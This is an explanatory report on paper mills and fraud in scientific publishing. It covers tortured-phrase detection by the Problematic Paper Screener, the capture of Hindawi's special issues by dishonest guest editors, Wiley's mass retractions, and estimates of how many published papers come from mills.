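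Reading individual articles removed much of the doubt. One, about heart valve patients, contained a diagram and description of a water leak detector. Another cited a paper by "W. Melody, W. Tune, W. Song", apparently because text-spinning software had replaced a surname with synonyms. The researchers estimated that the journal had accepted about 500 questionable articles, although none of the 1,078 they examined had a comment on PubPeer when they checked in June 2021. The publisher, Elsevier, investigated and found that peer review had fallen below the journal's standards. It retracted or removed 165 articles.

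A paper mill may have produced these papers, but this remains a suspicion. Cabanac and colleagues pointed to similar section headings, repeated use of block diagrams and a common set of colors, but these are weak markers, like the similar bar charts in the tadpole papers. An author can also use a free spinner without hiring a mill. A tortured phrase is therefore stronger evidence of disguised copying than of a mill.

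### The Problematic Paper Screener

The same researchers turned the search into a public website. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) describes it. The website starts from a list of phrases. Many come from volunteers who notice them in their own fields, and the site's administrators add the suggestions that seem unlikely to catch genuine papers. The list had 276 phrases in October 2021 and more than 8,000 by February 2026.

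The Screener regularly searches for these phrases in Dimensions, which covers about 130 million publications. Some phrases need extra conditions. For example, "bosom" counts only if "breast" also appears in the paper. Other rules match several words close together to catch variants.

A single match often means little. The list includes "surface region" when the paper also contains "surface area", and that combination alone retrieves 38,686 papers, many of which must be legitimate. The Screener therefore displays a paper only if it contains at least five listed phrases or one obvious one, such as "sign to clamor". As of June 29, 2026, it displayed 3% of the papers with any match, according to Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*.

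A person then has to read the paper and decide whether it is problematic or genuine. Anyone can do this and post the evidence on PubPeer, where the publisher may see it. Assessing the papers is the slow part of the process. By October 2021, volunteers had judged 744 of the 2,088 papers that the Screener's various searches had flagged.

Cabanac and a coauthor report in *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025) that by January 2025 the Screener had found nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases each and had contributed to more than 1,000 retractions. In *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct in Proceedings*, Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac give a slightly later count of 20,066 papers published from 2005 to 2024, which includes papers with fewer than five phrases if a person had judged them problematic.

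Publishers cannot run the Screener on a manuscript that is not yet in Dimensions, so in 2025 Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues built a separate program, described in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. It searches the text of an article directly, using regular expressions, which are rules for matching patterns of characters. They tested it on papers from Hindawi, whose journals had published many with tortured phrases. It flagged 2,455 papers, 1,948 of which the Screener had also flagged.

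The team had checked 200 results when it reported the test, and counted 100 true positives, 48 false positives and 52 false negatives, meaning papers with phrases that a detector should have found but didn't. About a third of the flags were wrong, and the program missed about a third of what it should have caught. A true positive was a paper in which both detectors had found listed phrases, and the team attributed the errors to things like special characters, faulty queries and text in figures that the program skipped. The test therefore measures how well the programs match phrases, not how often they flag an honest author's paper. The 200 results also came from the top of a list, so they may not be typical.

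Both programs find only phrases that someone has already listed. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, tried to find new ones with a language model trained on scientific papers. They hid each word in turn and measured the probability the model assigned to it based on the surrounding words. If the probability was low, they flagged the whole expression containing the word. The method found 87% of the tortured phrases in their test, but only 61% of the expressions it flagged were tortured. It wrongly flagged "brain tumor" and missed "convoluted neural system", so an expert still has to check each suggestion.

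### Conferences that keep accepting tortured papers

Of the 20,066 papers, 37% came from conference proceedings. Most of these were published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes the papers of many conferences. The worst case was an IEEE conference on computing and wireless communication held in Ethiopia in January 2024. The Screener flagged 260 of its 324 papers, which contained an average of 11 tortured phrases each. A reviewer who read one of these papers carefully would almost certainly have noticed at least one.

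Swart and colleagues looked up the organizers and reviewers named in the proceedings. Six of the 34 organizers had written a total of 31 papers that drew criticism on PubPeer, and publishers had retracted 21 of those papers. Of the 134 reviewers, 31 had also written papers criticized there. This suggests that some of the people responsible for checking the papers had little reason to object to this kind of text. It doesn't prove that anyone arranged the acceptances, and there is no comparison with the committees of ordinary conferences.

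*How a Tortured Conference Becomes a Series* (Swart, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) found that papers with tortured phrases tend to cluster in particular conference series, which is less likely to be an accident than a single bad conference. If authors were only slipping past overworked reviewers, the papers would probably be spread more evenly, and an organizer who learned of the problem would probably fix it before the next edition. Kendra Albert, a Harvard lecturer working with Cabanac, had already warned IEEE in August 2022 that its conferences might have systemic problems with peer review, according to Retraction Watch's *plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023).

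This is partly due to how the conferences are run. The researcher Yagmur Ozturk told Berroir (2026), in *« Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés »*, that outside organizers often run the review and IEEE receives only the final versions. Databases such as Scopus also index many proceedings, which makes authorship of these papers worth buying. Ozturk, Abalkina and two colleagues collected nearly 4,000 offers of authorship on IEEE conference papers, mostly from WhatsApp and Telegram groups, and matched 2,062 of them to published papers. Unlike tortured phrases alone, these matches are direct evidence that mills sell authorship in these proceedings.

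By February 2025, IEEE had attached an expression of concern to only 15 of the 260 flagged papers from the Ethiopian conference. Those 15 averaged four tortured phrases each, and IEEE had done nothing about the papers with more.

### Innocent phrases and better paraphrasers

Translation is the most plausible innocent cause. Pesquisa FAPESP attributes the phrases to text translated from English into another language and back, which can also be a way of disguising copied text. An honest author who writes in another language and uses a poor translator might also produce a few. But Cabanac and colleagues found it hard to believe that skilled scientists would use strange names for the basic concepts of their own field, particularly when the papers they cite use the normal ones. This argument is convincing for "arbitrary timberland" but much weaker for "picture recognition", which is also on the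 list and which a non-native speaker could easily write.

Some tortured phrases have legitimate uses, and because Dimensions ignores punctuation, a search can match two words from neighboring sentences. A paper can also quote the phrases to discuss them. For example, Besançon (2025), in *From “Arbitrary Timberland” To “Skyline Charts”*, considers whether disguised text threatens research on data visualization, and a search for tortured phrases would find that essay by its title.

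The rate of false positives depends on the threshold. In 2022 the Screener required only two phrases, and Hautemulle reports that at least 98% of the papers that met this criterion were confirmed as plagiarism on reassessment. The present threshold of five should produce even fewer false positives, although a single phrase is enough if it is obvious. A strict threshold also misses disguised papers whose authors corrected most of the phrases.

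Authors have offered other defenses. Cabanac told Retraction Watch that some say the phrases already exist in the literature or reflect regional preferences in style. Others say the substitutions help to avoid "unintentional plagiarism" by reducing matches with existing text, which comes close to admitting that they disguise copying.

Even when the copying is certain, it may be confined to a few paragraphs of background, and the experiments could still be real. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* treats the phrases as tips for finding suspect papers. Sometimes a tip leads to a more serious problem than copying. An early study that reported the drug ivermectin to be effective against COVID-19 used "Extreme Intense Respiratory Syndrome" for SARS, and a preprint website removed the study after critics found that its data did not match the trial's protocol.

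The method's main weakness is that it is easy to evade. Someone who knows the subject can correct the worst terms in a few minutes. The Screener also publishes its list so that journals can check manuscripts against it, and a mill can download the same file. Cabanac and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they feared any screening would start an arms race. A better paraphraser removes the signal even without the list, because it recognizes "random forest" as a single term and doesn't change it. Language models can do this, and Cabanac's failure to get tortured phrases from them suggests that they do it reliably. But he thinks they might eventually produce such phrases if enough papers containing them remain in the literature.

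### Tortured papers since 2022

Running totals of flagged papers cannot show whether tortured phrases are becoming less common, because the totals only go up and much of the rise comes from old papers that match newly listed phrases. Retractions also come late. In October 2025 Sage retracted a February 2022 paper on coronary arteries that called heart failure "cardiovascular breakdown". A year later IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers, one of which called smart grids "savvy lattices", as Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports.

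Counts by year of publication are more useful. With a threshold of two phrases, the Screener had found 416 papers from 2018, 638 from 2019, 1,135 from 2020 and more than 1,500 from 2021. Clausse and colleagues describe 2020 to 2022 as the period with the most flagged papers, although this appears to refer to Hindawi's journals, which may not be typical. Martel and colleagues report that 1,278 of the 11,945 papers flagged by mid-October 2023 were published that year. This is a fairly small share, but the year was not over and recent papers were still being added to the database.

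Tortured phrases had not disappeared by then. The Ethiopian conference, with its 260 flagged papers, took place more than a year after ChatGPT's release. In August 2026, Sage retracted 34 papers published in another of its journals between 2017 and 2025, citing tortured phrases as one of several reasons, according to Retraction Watch's *Sage issues dozens of retractions from two journals it acquired* (2026). Some producers evidently kept using spinners when better tools were available, perhaps because the conferences they supplied never rejected the papers.

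Tortured phrases have probably become less common since their peak, but these figures come from different lists and thresholds, and only a yearly count with a fixed list of phrases could confirm a decline. Even a clear decline would not necessarily mean that disguised copying had become less common. Language models may have replaced spinners, and some publishers now screen manuscripts for the phrases before publication. Either change would reduce the number of tortured phrases in print. Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* names 12 publishers that use the screener's list or results.

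## 2020 to 2023: the takeover of Hindawi's special issues and the mass retraction

Many papers with tortured phrases appeared in journals from the publisher Hindawi, which makes its articles free to read and charges authors for each one. Hindawi ran more than 70 automated checks on manuscripts, according to Jay Flynn, the head of research publishing at its parent company, Wiley. The checks did not keep the papers out, and they offered little protection once paper mills influenced the people who decided what to accept. In *Analysis of Batch Retraction of Papers from Hindawi Journals* (2024), Gao, Guo and colleagues counted 11,371 papers that Hindawi retracted in batches between November 2022 and March 2024, at least 11,340 of them from special issues.

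### Growth through special issues

Wiley, a large American publisher, announced in January 2021 that it was buying Hindawi. The price was almost $300 million, according to For Better Science (2023), a blog about research misconduct. Zhang (2023) recounts in *Is Hindawi “well-positioned for revitalization?”* that Wiley's executives expected many articles from Chinese authors, and that submissions then rose sharply at the journals that later had to retract papers. A year before the crisis affected Wiley's accounts, its chief executive told investors that Hindawi's output had grown by 36%, with "exceptional margins".

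Special issues produced much of this growth. Nick Wise, a fluid dynamics researcher at the University of Cambridge who investigates paper mills in his spare time, looked at the journal *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing*. Until a few years earlier it had published 100 to 200 papers a year. Wise (2022), in *What is going on in Hindawi special issues?*, gives these figures for it and two other Hindawi journals:

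| Journal | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2022, to October 12 |
|---|---|---|
| *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing* | 368 | 2,429 |
| *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience* | 163 | 3,079 |
| *Computational and Mathematical Methods in Medicine* | 225 | 1,488 |

A journal's own editors could hardly have handled such an increase, so Hindawi passed the work to guest editors. Individual special issues of the wireless journal ran to 182, 204 and 244 papers, about as many as the journal used to publish in a year. Wise argued in *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (Times Higher Education, 2022) that publishers should treat a tenfold increase as a warning. Growth alone does not prove fraud, since a publisher can honestly recruit more editors and advertise to more authors. But Hindawi had a financial reason not to treat its growth as a warning, because it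 earned a fee on every paper it accepted and nothing on those it rejected.

### How mills captured peer review

An author trying to cheat an ordinary journal must get past an editor and reviewers who are strangers. A special issue gives more of the power to one guest editor. Flynn explains that guest editors traditionally have some independence in commissioning articles and recruiting authors, because honest ones use their contacts to bring in work the journal would not otherwise receive. According to Gao and colleagues, Hindawi's guest editors also decided which papers to accept. A mill that controlled a guest editor could therefore supply the manuscripts, send them to friendly reviewers and accept them itself.

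The mill first had to get someone into the role. Flynn says some applicants invented credentials and backed them with fake profiles on academic networks and in the databases that publishers search for reviewers. Others used a real researcher's identity. Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023) describes a professor who used a former student's email account to handle all the correspondence for special issues of two Hindawi journals. The issues contained nearly 300 articles, which the Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop called "mostly meaningless gobbledegook". The student told his university he had known nothing about it.

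Mills could also pay existing editors. A January 2024 investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch, summarized in a George Washington University blog, began when Wise found a Chinese mill offering editors money on Facebook. Payments ran up to $20,000, and more than 50 editors had signed on. They worked for various publishers, so the investigation does not show how many of Hindawi's guest editors took money. Undark's *In a Tipster’s Note, a View of Science Publishing’s Achilles Heel* (2023) examined an anonymous email about an alleged guest-editing scheme that also went beyond Hindawi. Wise told the magazine that researchers associated with the alleged scheme had edited or written for at least 60 journal issues that were still online.

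A guest post on For Better Science (2022) describes how go-betweens in China found customers, partly through leaked personal data that included phone numbers and what each person needed to publish. Most staff at community colleges, polytechnics and non-teaching hospitals didn't know what a special issue was or who the guest editors were, so the go-betweens offered to handle the submission. The retracted papers fit this description. China's 50 most productive institutions contributed to 54.9% of the country's papers in 2021 and 2022, but Gao and colleagues found that they contributed to only 18.6% of the retracted papers with authors in mainland China. If these papers were bought, most of the buyers came from institutions that do little research but may still require publications for promotion.

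Finally, the papers needed reviews. According to Retraction Watch (2022), Hindawi found reviews that shared text, a few people who wrote a great many reviews, and reviewers who responded extremely quickly. The journals' readers could not see any of this. Bishop's slides *How open practices help prevention and detection of fraud* (2023) show what such a review can look like, using another mill's paper whose reviews were public. One reviewer rated the article "quite positively" but asked the authors to divide their long paragraphs and correct their typing. A second review called the paper "perfectly fine-tuned". Bishop searched for the first reviewer and found no sign of an academic with that name at the stated university.

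The gene papers of the previous decade had to look plausible to a stranger, but once a mill had captured a special issue's review process, its papers for that issue did not. The issue Wise examined most closely was supposed to be about harvesting energy for wireless devices, but none of its 62 papers had "energy" in the title. One was about the consumer market for table tennis "and Related IoT Applications" (IoT is the Internet of Things, everyday devices that connect to a network). Another assessed how junior middle school students learn to read Chinese. Wise thought the authors had realized that a paper could be about anything as long as its title contained a fashionable term such as "AI", "IoT" or "5G".

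### What Wise and Bishop found on the first page

Wise could tell that something was wrong with these 62 papers without reading them, by comparing the corresponding author's email address, printed on each paper, with the author's institution. Only four matched. Another 51 papers gave addresses at Ma'anshan University, where none of these authors worked, and the other seven gave addresses at two other universities. Every Ma'anshan address used a number beginning with 1940, and many of the numbers were nearly consecutive, so Wise inferred that someone had bought a block of accounts.

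An agency that translates and submits papers for honest researchers might use its own email accounts for convenience, but that would not explain why researchers studying table tennis and reading lessons all chose an issue about wireless energy. On July 12, 2022, the issue received 19 papers, 18 from the same email domain. The lead guest editor handled 60 of the 62 papers, so he had ample opportunity to notice the pattern. An anonymous PubPeer user found that the papers cited one researcher in Jordan 139 times, so the mill may have been selling citations as well as authorship.

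Wise found the same domain on at least 40 more papers in the wireless journal and on 114 papers in three other Hindawi journals. Before 2022, only two papers in the Dimensions database had used it for a corresponding author. Three addresses with numbers within ten of one another appeared in three different journals. An editor of a single journal would not have seen this sequence, but it was good evidence of a common supplier because honest authors would have had no reason to create it.

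Bishop used the dates on the papers instead. She found that guest editors whose special issues had PubPeer comments handled far more papers than other Hindawi editors, and did so remarkably quickly. The difference in numbers is partly expected, since an editor with hundreds of papers has more chances to attract a comment. The speed is harder to explain, because a heavier workload should slow an editor down.

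Bishop found that papers in the special issue Wise had examined took an average of about 20 days to go from submission to a revised version. That time had to cover finding reviewers, getting their comments and revising the paper. James Heathers, a researcher who investigates errors and fraud in published science, reports the figure in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*. He considers 60 days very fast and calls 20 impossible. One paper could move that quickly if everyone involved happened to be free, but an average of 20 days across 62 papers is much less plausible. Gao and colleagues applied Bishop's measure to all the retracted papers and found an average of 36 days, so this issue was fast even compared with them.

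Neither method required a reader to understand the science. COPE's advice to assess suspect papers as a batch worked much better than it had for the papers sold in Moscow, because the mill had put its papers in one issue under one editor. But a mill can easily remove both signs by buying addresses at several universities and waiting a few weeks before returning a fake review.

### From one special issue to 511 papers

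Hindawi began its own inquiry before Wise published his analysis. Richard Bennett, a Hindawi vice president, told Retraction Watch that in April 2022 a chief editor had raised concerns about papers in one special issue. The company's research integrity team examined the rest of the journal and found the same suspicious reviewers on many papers. The company then found the same people in other journals, using new software that displayed reviewer activity across all its titles. In August, Hindawi and Wiley formed a larger team that included data analysts and lawyers. The team listed compromised editors and reviewers, and in September it started assessing the papers they had handled.

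On September 28, 2022, Wiley announced that Hindawi would retract 511 papers from 16 journals. Bennett said the decision rested on "reviewer activity alone". Hindawi had to show only that the people who approved a paper could not be trusted, not that the paper's data were false or its text meaningless.

For Better Science noted that many of these papers had no comments on PubPeer. By January 2023, outside investigators had a list of almost 6,000 suspect Hindawi papers from 2021 and 2022, and Hindawi had not acted on most of them. The investigators could see the garbled text, odd email addresses and irrelevant references, but not the reviews. Hindawi could see who had reviewed each paper and when, so a fake review could lead it to a paper that looked acceptable from outside. A publisher that combined both kinds of evidence could have found more papers than Hindawi or the investigators did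 separately.

Bennett expected the problem to move, because shutting down a ring at one publisher could send the ring to another. Other publishers were also finding similar papers. IOP Publishing had announced nearly 500 retractions earlier that month, and PLOS had announced more than 100 in August.

### The pause, the delistings and the end of the name

Wiley paused publication of Hindawi's special issues from mid-October 2022 to mid-January 2023. It told investors only in March, when it reported that the pause had cost $9 million in revenue in one quarter. Wiley's shares fell 16% that day. However, Zhang found that papers continued to appear in special issues from November to January, though fewer from December onward.

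Hindawi published the first 508 retraction notices between November 16, 2022 and January 25, 2023. In March, Clarivate removed 19 Hindawi journals from Web of Science, and Scopus dropped 13 during the year. In April, Flynn announced that Hindawi would retract an estimated 1,200 more papers. In May, Hindawi closed four journals that it described as "heavily compromised by paper mills", including two of the three in the table above. The estimate of 1,200 proved much too low. Zhang counted 2,217 notices between May 24 and July 19 alone, including more than 500 on each of four days.

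By December 2023, Hindawi had retracted more than 8,000 papers that year. That was more than Retraction Watch had ever seen in a year from all publishers combined, according to its *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). By March 2024, the count had reached 11,371 across 51 journals. About three quarters of these papers had been published only in 2022, the year Wiley announced the first retractions.

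The jump in retractions in 2023 mostly shows when one publisher cleaned up, so it distorts the history of misconduct. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Making Sense of Retractions and Tackling Research Misconduct* (2024) points out that journals retracted about 10,000 papers that year, roughly as many as in the previous three years together, and takes this as a sign that misconduct is getting worse at an alarming rate. But some 8,000 of those papers were Hindawi's, and a publisher with the same problem that retracted nothing would have added nothing to the total.

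The losses were substantial, but Wiley was large enough to absorb them. In the quarter from August to October 2023, revenue from Hindawi was $18 million lower than a year earlier, while Wiley's total revenue was $493 million. Wiley expected to lose $35 million to $40 million in revenue over the full financial year. In December the company said it would drop the Hindawi name and move the remaining 200 or so journals into its own portfolio, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023). Wiley kept special issues, and on a page announcing the end of the brand, Hindawi (2024) still invited authors to publish in them and promised "positive citation impact".

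### Retraction by score and threshold

A retraction normally requires repeated correspondence with the authors and often with their university, which is hard for a publisher with thousands of suspect papers. Flynn told the magazine *Chemistry World* that Wiley had assigned 200 editorial staff to review by hand every paper that might be compromised.

The white paper that Hindawi published in December 2023 describes how they decided. Two assessors examined each paper for signs of manipulation, and a third settled disagreements. The assessment produced a combined score, and a threshold determined which papers Hindawi would retract. The standard retraction notice lists six indicators:

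- The topic does not fit the journal or special issue.
- Parts of the paper contradict one another about what the researchers did.
- The statement about where to find the data does not match the research.
- The paper cites irrelevant work.
- The text is incoherent or meaningless.
- Someone manipulated the peer review.

Gao and colleagues found 967 of these papers with the data statement "No data were used to support this study", although many of them contained original data. Someone had apparently pasted in a standard sentence without considering what the paper was about.

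None of the first five indicators proves that a mill was involved. An honest author can choose the wrong special issue, add a citation to please a reviewer, or write badly in a second language. An innocent explanation is less likely when a paper shows several indicators, which is the argument for a combined score. But the indicators are not independent, so one innocent cause could count twice. A bad translation, for example, could make a paper incoherent and also make its methods seem to contradict its results. The sixth indicator is the most direct evidence that the review process was captured, and it is the only one that outsiders could not check.

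*Research Integrity and the Challenges of Mass Retractions* describes a very similar procedure, which Tony Alves of the publishing technology company HighWire heard a large publisher explain at an industry meeting. Alves does not name the publisher, but the details suggest Hindawi: reused text in reviews, several unrelated special issues, and a team that included lawyers and analysts. The publisher deliberately blamed the editorial process and not the authors, which meant it did not have to establish what the authors had intended or wait for universities, which tend to investigate slowly.

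This made retraction faster. Hindawi retracted the papers an average of 526 days after publication, compared with 797 days in an earlier study of retracted natural science papers that Gao and colleagues cite. The procedure may not explain the whole difference, since readers had already reported many of the papers on PubPeer.

One retraction outside the procedure shows why retracting in batches made sense. A paper on wearable sensors for athletes became notorious on Twitter because its error bars, which should show the uncertainty of a measurement, were capital Ts pasted onto the chart. The journal retracted it individually in December 2022. Dozens of other papers from the same special issue had drawn no jokes and stayed up for months, until Hindawi retracted them as a batch.

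### What a notice says about a single paper

In July 2023 a Hindawi journal retracted a paper about the counterfeiting of academic journals. The notice, *Retracted: A Probe into the Counterfeiting of Academic Journals from Multiple Player Perspective* (2023), cites evidence of "one or more" of the six indicators without specifying which. It calls the article unreliable and adds that Hindawi has not investigated whether the authors knew of or took part in the manipulation. Thousands of other notices have the same wording, including one for a paper on library science, *Retracted: Hotspot Mining in the Field of Library and Information Science* (2023).

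A reader therefore cannot tell from the notice whether a retracted paper contained invented data, came from a mill, or was a real study handled by a dishonest editor. The reader can conclude only that Hindawi no longer had grounds to vouch for it. Gao and colleagues could not resolve this, because they could not determine with their method how many of the papers had incoherent text, irrelevant references or topics that did not fit.

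Some authors were probably honest. Hindawi's special issues had public calls for submissions, so a researcher could respond, pay the fee and receive two brief, friendly reviews without suspecting anything. Alves acknowledges that a mass retraction can always include a legitimate article. This risk was greatest in the first batch, where the decision to retract depended only on the reviewers' behavior.

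The distribution of retractions among editors suggests that Hindawi made some distinctions. Seven guest editors accounted for 2,123 of the retracted papers, nearly a fifth of the total. More than 200 others had only one retracted paper each, and most of those had handled other papers that Hindawi left in place. It evidently did not retract every paper an editor had handled, though this does not show how often the assessors were wrong. Even a long list of retractions does not prove an editor's guilt, since the student whose identity the professor had used is listed as the editor of 285 retracted papers.

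Asking the authors would not necessarily have shown who was honest. Another publisher that Alves describes contacted authors at least twice over several weeks and let them comment before it published a notice, but the vast majority never replied. Their silence was not necessarily an admission, because the person who reads the corresponding author's email may work for the mill. In the special issue that Wise examined, a message to the printed address would have reached an account at a university where most of the authors had never worked.

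The delistings also hurt honest authors, even those whose papers were not retracted. A paper in a journal that Web of Science had just dropped might no longer count toward a promotion. Zhang describes authors urging one another to ask Hindawi to get papers indexed that were published before the delisting, and others complaining that Hindawi was slow to let them withdraw accepted manuscripts. COPE did not recommend offering possibly innocent authors a fresh review until 2025.

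### How much Wiley could have known

Wiley presented itself mainly as the victim of a sophisticated fraud by outsiders. Flynn wrote that Wiley took full responsibility for what it published, but also that it had identified the mills in September 2022 and "immediately alerted the industry". The white paper attributes the failure to blind trust in guest editors and reviewers. Gao and colleagues note that it does not discuss negligence or misconduct by Hindawi's own staff. Flintoft (2024), a senior Wiley publisher, was somewhat franker in a later set of slides, *Publishing integrity*, describing an industry that had relied on "trust and tradition" and made few checks on the identity of authors, reviewers or editors.

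Bishop replied to Flynn that the company had let in dishonest editors, who then filled whole issues, but it still seemed to assume that fraudulent authors had slipped past honest editors. More checks on manuscripts, Bishop argued, would do little to stop dishonest editors. Elisabeth Bik, who had exposed the tadpole papers, was less certain about the editors' motives. In Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023), she allowed that they might have been "asleep at the wheel" and not knowingly involved.

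Heathers argues that Wiley had no excuse for missing the problem. A physics journal had explained how special-issue scams work in December 2019, and in December 2020 another journal described how impostors had taken over one of its issues. Readers had also left more than 2,000 PubPeer comments on Hindawi papers before August 2022, when Heathers says Wiley noticed the problem. Hindawi had said publicly that it did not actively monitor PubPeer and looked into comments only if someone reported them directly.

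Hindawi's team was already investigating in April 2022, so the delay after the purchase was about 15 months, not the 20 that Heathers gives. He quotes only five of the comments, and the earliest is about reused images, which alone do not suggest a captured editor. An unknown number of the 2,000 comments are also about ordinary errors. But the other examples include tortured phrases, meaningless mathematics and irrelevant citations, and Zhang reports comments on papers in hundreds of special issues from 2021 onward. A publisher that read the comments regularly would probably have discovered the pattern well before its chief editor complained.

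The word "sophisticated" fits only part of the fraud. Stolen identities and invented profiles could deceive a careful editor, but such an editor would have caught a table tennis paper in an issue on wireless energy, or the article on the ideological education of the Chinese Communist Party that Zhang found in an issue about AI in healthcare. That article had passed peer review on the day it was submitted. The evidence of negligence is therefore strong. Zhang also wants an open investigation of "internal bad actors" at the company, but the evidence for deliberate complicity is much weaker and is mostly that Hindawi profited from each paper.

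Wiley's conduct after September 2022 is harder to defend, because by then it knew about the problem. In October 2023, more than a year after the first announcement, it published the last of the papers it would eventually retract. In March 2023 Hindawi published a paper accepted under the student's stolen identity, although the impersonation was already public. In July one of the four closed journals published a paper that it had accepted 604 days earlier.

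Heathers's claim about the legal consequences is less well supported. In *The Hindawi Files. Part 3* he notes a $3.7 million settlement in Wiley's 2023 annual report and concludes that shareholders had sued over Hindawi. Several law firms had advertised for clients, but the report does not name Hindawi in its description of the case. It describes the case as relating to "consideration for a previous acquisition", and consideration is the legal term for what a buyer pays. That sounds at least as much like a dispute over a purchase price as a shareholder suit.

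He is right that the cleanup was incomplete. About two years after the first announcement, Heathers searched the Hindawi archive for the word "bosom" and immediately found a paper on breast cancer that still had no retraction notice, in which the two kinds of calcification were "microcalcification and microcalcification". A special issue on deep learning still contained a survey of junior software developers and a proposal to put COVID data on a blockchain. Wiley had moved these papers to its own website along with the rest.

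Publishers could also be slow to act on a report about a single paper. In April 2023, Bik pointed out on PubPeer that several figures in a 2021 Hindawi paper on bone cancer looked identical to figures in an earlier, retracted paper. Another investigator wrote to the publisher a few months later. Retraction Watch reported in *19 months and counting* (2024) that the 2021 paper still carried no notice of any kind.

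## 2022 to 2026: estimates of how many papers come from mills

The 11,371 papers that Hindawi retracted in batches came from one publisher's cleanup and don't measure the total number of mill papers. Journals worldwide had retracted around 55,000 papers by early 2025, according to The Conversation's *Fake papers are contaminating the world’s scientific literature*, but many of those had nothing to do with mills, and most mill papers probably remain undetected. Researchers have tried to estimate the total, some from the manuscripts that publishers receive and others by running detectors on published papers.

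### What publishers find among their submissions

In June 2022, COPE and the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers (STM), a trade body, released a joint report on paper mills. COPE says the report drew on data from publishers and on interviews with their staff, outside investigators and Retraction Watch. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), the data covered 53,000 manuscripts submitted to six publishers, and the suspect share ranged from 2% to 46% depending on the journal. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* dates the manuscripts to 2019–2021, before Hindawi's worst year.

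The range is so wide partly because mills choose their targets. They probably return to journals that have already accepted their manuscripts, so a journal that lets a few through may soon receive many more. Most journals could expect about 2%, according to Plagiarism Today's *Researcher Claims 2% of Published Papers Resemble Paper Mill Works*. The figure of 46% therefore describes a badly affected journal and is a poor guide to science as a whole. The publishers also took the data from their own investigations, which probably overrepresent journals with known problems. Two journals put their own share at 5% and at 5% to 10%, but both made their estimates after noticing mill submissions, and *How to fight fake papers* calls such figures unrepresentative.

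Mills' share of submissions also differs from their share of publications, because journals reject many manuscripts and a mill can send a rejected one elsewhere, where it counts as a submission again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers write 1,000 genuine papers and submit each to two journals on average, while mills write 50 papers and submit each to ten. Mills then account for 500 of the 2,500 submissions, or 20%. If every paper is eventually published, they account for 50 of the 1,050 publications, or about 5%. At a journal with a captured editor, mills' share of publications is instead larger than their share of submissions, because the journal accepts all of their papers and rejects some of the genuine ones.

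The two shares are easy to confuse. *Fake paper identification in the pool of withdrawn and rejected manuscripts*, for example, discusses how many publications are fake and cites the 2022 report for an estimate that about 2% of papers are fake.

Later figures from publishers differ even more. Wiley reported that a new screening tool had flagged up to one in seven submissions to hundreds of its journals. In September 2025, STM's Integrity Hub, a screening system that many publishers share, was intercepting about 1,000 of the 125,000 papers it screened each month, or 0.8%, for suspected mill activity (STM, 2025). By June 2026 it was screening 200,000 a month and still intercepting about 1,000, or 0.5% (STM, 2026).

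Wiley counted everything a tool flagged, whereas the hub's number presumably excludes papers that editors cleared after a closer look. The hub's number also excludes mill papers that nobody recognized, so it cannot be used to estimate prevalence. Oddly, interceptions did not rise when screening grew by 60%. The publishers that joined in between may receive fewer mill papers, or mills may have become better at getting past the tools. "About 1,000" may also be a loose figure that STM has not updated.

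### Papermill Alarm

Adam Day, who runs the data company Clear Skies, estimated that about 2% of all papers published in 2022, and 3% of those in biology and medicine, resembled the products of paper mills. Over 20 years, he counted more than 400,000 such papers, about seven times as many as journals had retracted for any reason. According to Chemistry World, his program, Papermill Alarm, uses deep learning to compare the style of a paper's title and abstract with that of known mill papers.

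Critics objected quickly. Day had shared the analysis only with the journal *Nature* and had not explained how the program worked, partly to stop mills from learning to evade it. Plagiarism Today reports particular concern that it would flag genuine papers that happened to follow a similar template. The secrecy makes sense, but it prevents outsiders from checking the error rate. Even a small error rate would matter a great deal, because if the program wrongly flagged just 1% of genuine papers, about half of the 2% would be false positives. The program could also miss many mill papers, such as those International Publisher sold in Moscow, which had no common template.

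### Editors, shared images and a broker

In 2025, Richardson and colleagues looked for traces of the organizations behind the papers. Their best-known result is that the 45 flagged editors at *PLOS ONE* handled almost a third of the journal's retracted articles.

To find such editors, the researchers calculated the probability that each of the journal's 18,329 editors would reach their observed number of retracted papers by chance. They used a Poisson binomial test, which treats every accepted paper as a toss of a coin weighted by the journal's retraction rate for that year.

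The researchers also applied a standard correction for running many tests at once, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged editors to 5%. A simplified example shows why this was necessary. *PLOS ONE* has retracted about 0.25% of its articles. At that rate, an editor who had accepted 100 papers would have only about a 0.2% chance of seeing three or more retracted. But if all 18,329 editors had accepted 100 papers each, nearly 40 would reach three by luck alone.

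The test flagged 45 editors, 22 for retractions and 33 for papers with PubPeer comments, with some flagged for both. Based on the published percentages, journal staff had retracted roughly 6% of the articles these editors handled, compared with about 0.2% of articles handled by other editors. The remaining 94% or so of the flagged editors' articles had not been retracted, either because they were sound or because nobody had finished checking them.

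Some of the concentration could have innocent explanations. A journal that finds one bad paper may then check everything else the same editor handled, which would concentrate the retractions even if mill papers were spread more evenly. Retraction rates also differ between fields, and the researchers had enough data to adjust for this only in cell biology, where the result held.

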